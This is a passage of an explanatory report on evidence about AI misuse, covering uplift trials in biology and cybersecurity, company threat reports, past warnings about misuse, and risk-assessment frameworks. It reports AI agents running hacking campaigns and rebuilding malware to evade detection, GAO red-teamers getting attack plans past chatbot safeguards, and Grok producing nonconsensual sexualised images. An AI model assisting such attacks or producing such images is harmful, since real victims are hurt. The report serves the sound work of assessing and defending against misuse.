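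Bad advice was therefore part of the problem. Models from 2025 made several important errors that 2026 models don't make, and they were much worse at handling badly written questions. The 29 participants who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so we can't assume that 41% of all participants would have succeeded with better advice. But the role of bad advice makes the trial weaker evidence that the need for manual skill would keep protecting the public as models improved.

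### Biology on a computer

AI has helped beginners much more in studies without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and about 17% with AI.

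Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4 with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of one to 19. The design was also weaker than in the laboratory trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered most of the question types, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had some programming experience, typically did one coding task each under randomly assigned conditions.

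Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone also often did better than the beginners using them. On such tasks, uplift partly measures whether people can recognise a good answer and leave it unchanged, whereas in laboratory work a person still has to carry out the instructions.

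The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had people write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, but not carry them out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for non-experts with AI than for those with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), odds 4.7 times higher would mean a 54% success rate with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

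Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. This is compatible with the laboratory trial, in which four people with AI succeeded. The quoted finding doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

| Trial | Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Effect and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio of rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
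| Hong and colleagues | Succeeded at a typical laboratory task, from the combined analysis | – | – | Ratio of rates 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | about 17% | about 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| AISI | Wrote feasible laboratory instructions | – | – | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from such results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of beginners would miss that effect. Among the beginners in the laboratory trial, previous experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but hardly any had much experience.

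Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, they randomly gave half of 157 people access to AI for simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of AI's effects on whether people completed a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

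Novices gained most at the start of each attack, as they had in the laboratory. Early help matters if it keeps someone from giving up, because a person who persists may find the remaining skills elsewhere. Half the AI users had requests refused, and 40% of those users had to follow up at least three times. Their results therefore reflect both the models' abilities and the models' safeguards.

### Why a null result ages quickly

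Developers launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers involved. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Its results came out in February 2026, six months after the last participant finished. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the results of such a trial will nearly always be about models that people have stopped using.

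This delay matters more for a null result than for a positive one. If a model from 2025 had clearly helped beginners, a more capable successor would probably help them too, unless its developer had prevented it. A finding that a model did not help much applies only to that model and the people who used it. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Older models would have been least likely to help beginners with such tasks.

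The way people use AI also changes. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. Better technique might not have made a difference, because people who used AI more or uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But this comparison was not randomized, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

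After learning the results, the forecasters expected slow change. Their median forecast was that, if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Improvement may be faster than that, because 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Neither prediction can replace another trial, and METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests of the models still predict what people can do with them.

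Small trials can be faster, but they establish less. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a virus with either the AI company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offered beginners "material bio uplift". A comparison of two models can't show this, because both could help a great deal and by the same amount. The comparison is better suited to assessing marginal risk, the risk Beam adds to what already exists, since an attacker who can already use Kimi K3 gains little from an equally helpful alternative. But a trial this small could easily miss a difference between the models.

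### Volunteers and real users

All these experiments used volunteers, usually paid, whose reasons to be careful, honest or persistent differed from those of the people whose behaviour the experiments are meant to predict.

In experiments on advice, a wrong answer rarely costs participants more than a small bonus. Real patients have more reason to check, but they may also be frightened, in pain or unable to reach a doctor, which could make them more trusting. The experiments could therefore either exaggerate or understate overreliance. The differences they find between conditions are probably more reliable than the absolute rates of overreliance. For example, there is no obvious reason why persuasive explanations of wrong answers would become harmless when the stakes rise.

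In the die-roll task, a person could gain 25 cents by cheating fully, with no risk of punishment. Larger rewards might tempt more people to cheat, but the fear of getting caught might deter them. Cheating in the task does predict behaviour outside the laboratory, such as travelling without a ticket. But people in the experiments were either required to delegate or offered the chance, while a dishonest person outside has to think of using a machine and trust that it won't expose them. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in the studies with language models said they would rather do it themselves in future.

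The differences are greatest in the uplift trials. Participants in the laboratory trial had at most 156 hours, in four-hour sessions, and could not study the tasks at home or ask another person for help. They received hourly pay whether they succeeded or not, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. A determined attacker could work for a year, recruit a friend who had a skill they lacked, and abandon any approach that wasn't working. Attackers are also self-selected. The trial estimated the average benefit to 77 people, most of them undergraduates, but the danger comes from the few who would get furthest. Their benefit could be much larger or smaller than the average.

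Other differences made the trial easier than an attack. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, connect the tasks into a complete project or hide their work from suppliers, neighbours and the police. The models also ran without their usual safety classifiers. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

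Researchers could remove some of these differences by recruiting people with more experience, or by giving participants more time, better training with AI or a larger reward for success. But they can't randomly assign an intent to kill, and no ethics committee would let them give real attackers a laboratory to test whether they succeed.

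## Detected misuse, and how earlier predictions of misuse fared

Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from the ones who got caught. Their cases show what attackers ask an AI to do. Experts have warned about the misuse of language models since at least 2019, so these cases also show how some of the warnings turned out.

### How misuse comes to light

AI companies have the best view of misuse. Their software flags suspicious accounts, investigators look at what those accounts did, and the companies ban them and describe selected cases in public threat reports. Companies can do this only for models they run themselves. Once people can download a model, investigators have to look for traces elsewhere, such as in criminal forums or leaked chat logs. Journalists can also find things that no log contains. Goldstein and Sastry mention a CNN reporter who found that people working for a disinformation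 business in Ghana used phones instead of laptops and shared a rent-free flat.

Incident databases collect cases of detected misuse so that researchers can count and compare them. Those in aviation and healthcare often include near misses and events that harmed nobody. AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports, so they tend to miss attacks that failed without attracting attention.

If careful attackers use AI differently from careless ones, the detected cases are a biased sample, and collecting more of them doesn't correct the bias. Bengio and colleagues conclude that scams, blackmail and sexual images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited.

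*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to count cases of misuse. It sorted about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used an AI system's ordinary abilities, and in the rest they attacked the system itself. The most common tactics involved imitating people, for example by cloning a voice. About 27% of cases aimed to influence public opinion, 21% to make money from products or content, and 18% to defraud somebody. Most cases needed little technical skill. News coverage probably distorts these shares, because reporters are more likely to cover a fake video of a president than a scam letter with improved grammar.

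### Influence operations

Covert influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI published its first report on them in May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) describes an Israeli operation that used AI to write articles and comments and to invent the people who posted them. Every operation in OpenAI's report mixed AI text with human work. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said AI increased the volume of material and improved translations but didn't solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

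By 2026, some operators had found ways round that problem, mostly without AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russians ran a supposed research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its purpose was mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some of its work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. It hired local people, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents.

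The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly had it write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. Two groups of accounts that probably came from China used it in a similar way. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that one group posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's full *June 2026 Threat Report* adds that accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, help with spreadsheets and polished work reports.

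However, OpenAI may have seen only part of the work. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and may use different AI models at different points. An operator who writes reports with ChatGPT and propaganda with a downloaded model would look to OpenAI like someone who only writes reports.

OpenAI rates influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. It put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Some of the evidence that the operations succeeded comes from the operatives, who said news outlets had picked up their false stories. People reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, so outsiders should check these claims against what the outlets published.

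The operations reached further than in 2024, but more because of front organisations than because of better text. Another Russian campaign took the same approach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

### Hackers and their agents

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI was giving attackers "productivity gains" in tasks like doing research and writing malicious software. The May edition described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use. The November edition reported that attackers were increasingly deploying groups of AI agents that worked together.

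Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. ITPro, a technology news site, describes an example from a Google report. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud computers and set up a team of agents there. In under six hours, the criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details.

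Google announced in November that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", though its definition of this stage still includes at least one human operator (Mancini, 2026, *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*). John Hultquist, the company's chief threat analyst, said that the attacks exploit known problems that nobody has fixed, with much greater speed and scale, rather than using groundbreaking methods.

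Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because individuals ran campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving spies, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals. The harms range from fake dating apps to the surveillance of dissidents. In most of the hacking operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, singles out an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

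One of the criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Theft and extortion are old crimes, and Anthropic says that such criminals were already searching the internet for ways in before AI. In this sense, AI let criminals do what they could already do with less effort. But it also gives this ability to people who could never have assembled a team of hackers, which increases the number of potential attackers.

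A Russian espionage group provides the best evidence of a change in how attacks work. Defenders normally study a hacking tool, learn to detect it and block it, which forces the attackers to spend time building another. This group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its tools, and rebuild any that were detected. If attackers can do this faster than defenders can respond, a defence that used to delay them for weeks may delay them very little, though Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory". The group's targets, more than 20 organisations concentrated in Ukraine and Europe, were ordinary ones for Russian spies.

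These judgements about uplift are much weaker evidence than a trial, because Anthropic's investigators estimated what each attacker could have done without AI and had no comparison group. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues had one, and found little clear effect on whole attacks. But its participants were volunteers, whereas Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical of misuse. Both findings could therefore be correct for the people studied.

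### Counting banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible damage.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered. This smaller group scored higher than average (56.4 compared with 46.8). A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), which fits Anthropic's claim that skill matters less than it used to.

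The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for hacking and that their actions carry higher risk. The sample can't show that more people are doing so, because it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. The claim of higher risk is more plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

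An invented example shows how much detection could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 minor offenders and 200 serious ones, and the company catches 200 minor and 100 serious offenders. Serious offenders then make up a third of its bans. If it later catches all 200 serious offenders and the same number of minor ones, the serious offenders' share rises to half, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

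### Fraud and fake listeners

Much misuse is ordinary fraud. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include several romance scams and other frauds. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient and free of errors. OpenAI estimated at the time that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. ChatGPT may still have caused more fraud than it prevented, because one scammer can write to thousands of people, but a count of banned scammers would leave out the benefit.

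Music streaming has unusually good data on misuse. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often songs are played, so a fraudster can make money by uploading songs and having a program play them. A few unknown songs with millions of plays would attract attention, but AI lets the fraudster make thousands of songs and spread the plays among them.

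At those rates, fraudulent plays of AI tracks would account for at most about 2.5% of all streams. The fraud takes royalties from musicians, but it is not a catastrophe. It is also easy to overlook when predicting how people might misuse a system that writes songs, because people are more likely to worry about imitations of famous singers than about songs that no human is meant to hear.

### Picturing the wrong attacker

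Misuse can also come from people experts weren't worried about. Goldstein and Sastry give an example from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that publishing source code for encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them, would help the Soviets break into American networks. That didn't happen, but criminals used encryption to hide evidence, including images of child sexual abuse.

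The analysts were right that publishing the code would help somebody do harm, but wrong about who would do it and how. This may have been partly because they considered a rival government's interests but not how much each group would gain from the code. The Soviet Union had its own cryptographers, so published code was less useful to it than to a criminal who had none.

Goldstein and Sastry use the case to show how badly security experts can misjudge misuse. One possible cause is mirroring, the assumption that adversaries will misuse a system in the way the analyst would. An intelligence analyst thinks of spying. A researcher who writes for a living may expect propagandists to want eloquent articles, when they also want help formatting spreadsheets and writing weekly reports. Goldstein and Sastry imagine experts who expect terrorists to ask a chatbot for a new chemical weapon, when the terrorists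 actually ask for help with timing, location and communication, which a company that tested only for chemistry would miss.

Mirroring, or assuming that other people want what we want, can make experts worry too little about misuse as well as too much. People who would never want a sexual image of a colleague may underestimate how many others would. The usual remedy is to ask people with different experience, such as police officers, fraud investigators and victims. Studying how people misused earlier technologies also helps. Neither remedy would help much with a use that only a new technology makes possible.

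### GPT-2 and the flood of fake text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version. It warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI followed with larger versions in stages and released the full model in November.

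In *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which had been public since August. If those scores are a fair guide, releasing the full model gave propagandists very little that they didn't already have.

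OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably wasn't what prevented misuse. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released it, two recent Brown University graduates trained and released a very similar copy. No wave of fake news followed either release. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and a propagandist who had to discard most of its output could have hired a writer instead.

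The uses on OpenAI's list appeared later. The Israeli operation of 2024 used AI for articles, comments and invented identities, and romance scammers now use chatbots to impersonate people. These users had much better models, which could follow instructions and work in many languages. OpenAI was roughly right about what people would do, but about five years early. Its warning gave no date and no estimate of how many people would misuse the model, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

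Staged release was also useful whether or not the warning was right, because it gave researchers nine months to study how to detect the model's text and how extremists might adapt the model. The drawback was that it delayed people with harmless uses. For GPT-2, the benefit and the drawback were both small. A delay of the same length would be a far bigger drawback for a model that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

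### The elections of 2024

About half the world's people lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many experts feared that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) would mislead voters. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The US communications regulator fined him $6 million.

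Few cases like it followed. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated disinformation in that year's UK, French and European Parliament elections. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive; some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate a candidate's speech. They argued that the makers of most of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption.

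These counts can leave out fake recordings that spread through private messages, where no fact-checker sees them. They also measure how much fake content people found, not how many votes it changed, and one fake in a close race could matter more than a thousand elsewhere. But enough fake content to decide elections in many countries would have been hard to miss.

Some companies did take precautions. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden in the month before the vote. These requests show demand for such images, though many users probably wanted a joke. They are weaker evidence that the refusals protected the election, because other image generators were available. In August 2024, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began making pictures of politicians with few restrictions.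 People used it to make many absurd images of candidates, but the feared crisis didn't happen.

The better explanation is that whether voters believe a claim depends more on who makes it and what they already think than on how realistic the evidence looks. Propagandists had plenty of easy ways to lie before AI. This was Nimmo's point about distribution, and it helps explain why the Russian operators of 2026 built a research centre instead of just producing more text.

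It is too early to dismiss the fear altogether. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes, but the same video might have changed the result of a race decided by a few thousand votes. Fake recordings have also become cheaper and more convincing since 2024, so one year's elections aren't enough to predict what will happen in later ones.

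### Sexualised images of real people

People were already using deepfakes mainly to make pornography without the consent of those shown while politicians worried about their effect on elections. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornography of this kind. Anyone who had looked at how people were using the technology, rather than at what it could do to a democracy, would have expected sexual abuse to be the more common problem.

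In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok is part of X, so a user could make the request in a public reply and the image would appear under the woman's own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit ones, and it doesn't show how many of the people were real or had consented.

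X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026. Within a week, it said it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in the UK and the EU opened investigations.

The EU then changed its law to ban AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It is too recent to know how well the ban works. It may do more to change large companies' products than to stop people who run a downloaded model at home.

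In this case, the warnings were correct but the precautions were missing. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but Grok made the abuse free, immediate and public. Other leading chatbots could also edit photographs, but they refused most requests to undress people, and none produced a comparable flood of such images. The comparison isn't perfect, because those chatbots weren't built into a social network with hundreds of millions of potential victims. Still, it is good evidence that a company's choices can greatly change how many people misuse a system, even if the same people want to misuse it.

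### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

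Five days later, nobody had reported mass exploitation. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had broken into decoy servers, which a researcher had left vulnerable to see whether anyone would attack them.

The decoys show that some people had a working attack and wanted to use it, so the alarm had some basis. They also suggest that unpatched servers were in danger. But five days is a short time, and an attacker who gets into a server unnoticed may wait months before using the access. A few decoys also can't show how many attackers there were or how many real websites they tried.

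Google's November findings make the fear look more reasonable. Attackers now use AI agents to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on it. Every time a fix is published, attackers therefore race to exploit the flaw before people install the fix. The same tools also helped the defenders here, since AI found the flaws. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders may depend less on the models than on how quickly small businesses update their websites.

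### Alarm, prevention or bad timing

When predicted widespread misuse doesn't happen, the warning may have been needless because few people wanted to do what it described. It may also have been right and led people to prevent the harm, or it may have come before the technology was good enough. A low level of misuse doesn't by itself show which explanation is correct.

The most useful evidence comes from places where nobody took the precaution. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. If precautions had prevented the misuse, there would be, say, a 10% chance of seeing little misuse where they were absent. If the warning was needless or early, the chance would be 80%. Observing little misuse there cuts the probability that prevention explains the quiet from a third to

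$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8} \approx 6\%$$

These figures are invented, but the case of GPT-2 is similar. An unrestricted copy was available for months, and little happened. The remaining two explanations are that the warning was early or that it was needless, and one has to wait to tell them apart. Suppose misuse is 80% likely to appear as the technology improves if the warning was early, but only 10% likely if it was needless. If misuse does appear, an early warning becomes eight times as probable as a needless one.

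| Warning | What followed | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Published encryption would help Soviet spies | Criminals used it to hide evidence | Right about danger, wrong about the attacker |
| GPT-2 would automate fake news, impersonation and spam | Little known misuse in 2019, but similar uses of better models by 2024 | Bad timing |
| Deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections | Few viral cases, and cheaper tricks did the same job | Mostly needless alarm for that year |
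| People would make sexual images of others without consent | Already the main use of deepfake videos in 2019, and a flood from Grok in 2026 | Correct warning, missing precautions |
| Attackers would exploit the PHP flaws on a mass scale | Attacks on decoys, but no reported mass exploitation within five days | Prevention is plausible, but the follow-up is short |

"Bad timing" can excuse any failed prediction, so it needs strict limits. Somebody who warned of an election crisis in 2024 can always say it will come in 2028. The excuse is reasonable only if the person can name what was missing, such as a model that writes well in many languages, and the misuse appears once that is available. The excuse is much easier to judge if the original prediction gave a date and a number.

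Stopped attempts can be evidence that prevention works, but some are stronger evidence than others. A refused request shows only what somebody typed. Google reported stronger evidence when it discovered a working exploit that an attacker had planned to use on a wide scale, and said that finding it early may have prevented the attack. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* carries an Associated Press report that Anthropic had blocked research which could have led to biological weapons. That case is harder to interpret because the same research might have served a harmless purpose, and blocking it doesn't reveal how far the person would have got. For harms that one person in a million might attempt, even years without an attack would be weak evidence that nobody will try.

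Knowing what blocked users do next would help separate the explanations. If most give up, the refusal probably prevented some harm. If they switch to another model and finish the job, the company records a success, but the victim is no better off. Threat reports seldom contain this information, because a company usually can't see what people do after it bans them. Companies could learn more by sharing details of banned accounts with each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do in some cases with the authorities or other firms, and by publishing how many attempts they stopped before any harm occurred. Investigators who trace an attack could also record which models refused to help and which did not.

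## How risk assessments turn expectations about users into a judgement

Before releasing an AI system, a developer can test it and study how people used earlier ones, but cannot yet observe how people will use the new one. The developer still has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what limits. Researchers have proposed ways to make these decisions from incomplete evidence, and regulators have begun to require some of the same steps.

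### Can it, how well, and does anyone?

Goldstein and Sastry divide the assessment of a possible misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Testers first find out whether the system can do the harmful task even once. Researchers then measure how well it does the task compared with other tools, and investigators look for people who use it that way.

Plausibility tests usually take the form of red-teaming, in which testers behave like hostile users. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recently ran a similar test. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop the office's investigators from developing detailed attack plans. This result leaves little doubt that a determined person could get a plan, but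 it doesn't show that the plan is better than one the person could have made without AI, or that any terrorist has asked for one.

A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a better prompt might have worked. Researchers improved one model's performance by adding "Take a deep breath" to the request, which few testers would have thought to try. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, in which testers treat a misuse as plausible if the system nearly manages the task and extra training or tools could close the gap. The choice of tester also matters, because a company's own staff know the system best but may have reasons to play down what they find, while outside experts often have to sign agreements that limit what they can publish.

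Performance tests need a comparison. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the study didn't include a comparison with a search engine, which might have helped just as much. Later studies with a comparison had less clear results, as did the uplift trials with beginners. In a performance test outside the laboratory, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI, and the legislators answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. Somebody could therefore use AI to fake public opinion, but we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone will, because researchers sent the letters.

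At the last stage, investigators try to establish who uses the system, for what, and how often. This replaces guesses about intentions with real cases, but it covers only the cases that are detected.

| Stage | What it can settle | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether the system can do the task, if testers succeed | Whether it is any use to an attacker, and whether a failed test missed something |
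| Performance | How much better, cheaper or more reliable it is than other tools | Who would try it, and how defenders would respond |
| Observed use | That some people do use it this way, and how | How many others go undetected, and what people will do with the next model |

The stages cover only misuses that somebody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of an AI that can imitate voices and broadcast on air traffic control channels. Nobody will test whether pilots would obey it unless somebody imagines that they might. The framework also deals mainly with people using AI rather than agents acting by themselves. It covers only how likely a misuse is, and CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published a summary, leaves severity to other research. A developer that has completed all three stages therefore still needs an estimate of severity to calculate expected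 harm.

The same questions, with small changes, apply to overreliance. A developer can ask whether a wrong answer could mislead someone, how often people in an experiment accept one, and how many users act on wrong answers in ordinary life. The last question is again the hardest to answer, because most people who follow bad advice don't know that it was bad.

### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a more detailed way to make the comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They designed it for models whose weights anyone can download, but most of it applies to any system. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which can be illustrated by the case of a swindler who clones a young man's voice and phones the man's grandmother to ask for money.

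The assessor starts with a threat model, which states who could cause which harm and how. Here it would include where the swindler gets a recording of the grandson. In the next two steps, the assessor describes how often swindlers already succeed without the AI, by imitating a relative themselves, and what already stops them, such as banks that delay unusual transfers. The assessor then estimates the marginal risk, which is how many more grandmothers would lose money because of the cloned voice. Fifth, the assessor asks how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk. A family could agree on a password, for example, but many families won't. Finally, the assessor writes down the assumptions and uncertainties.

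Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one researcher may show that a model gives dangerous instructions and another that a library has the same instructions, and both can be right without having estimated the marginal risk.

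The method's weak point is the choice of baseline. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, as Reflection did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk. But 20 releases that each add 5% would multiply the risk by about 2.7. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before any of these models came out.

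### What the rules require developers to foresee

The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This could include use that isn't meant to cause harm, such as a clinic's receptionist using appointment-booking software to decide which patients are most urgent. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use.

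That duty doesn't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the duty may not apply to many general-purpose assistants. Most agents fall under the Act, but a system counts as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice.

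The definition also works poorly for these assistants because it depends on an intended purpose. If a company says its assistant is for "any task", hardly any use falls outside that purpose, however harmful the result. If the company instead lists a few approved uses, it can foresee that millions of people will ignore the list.

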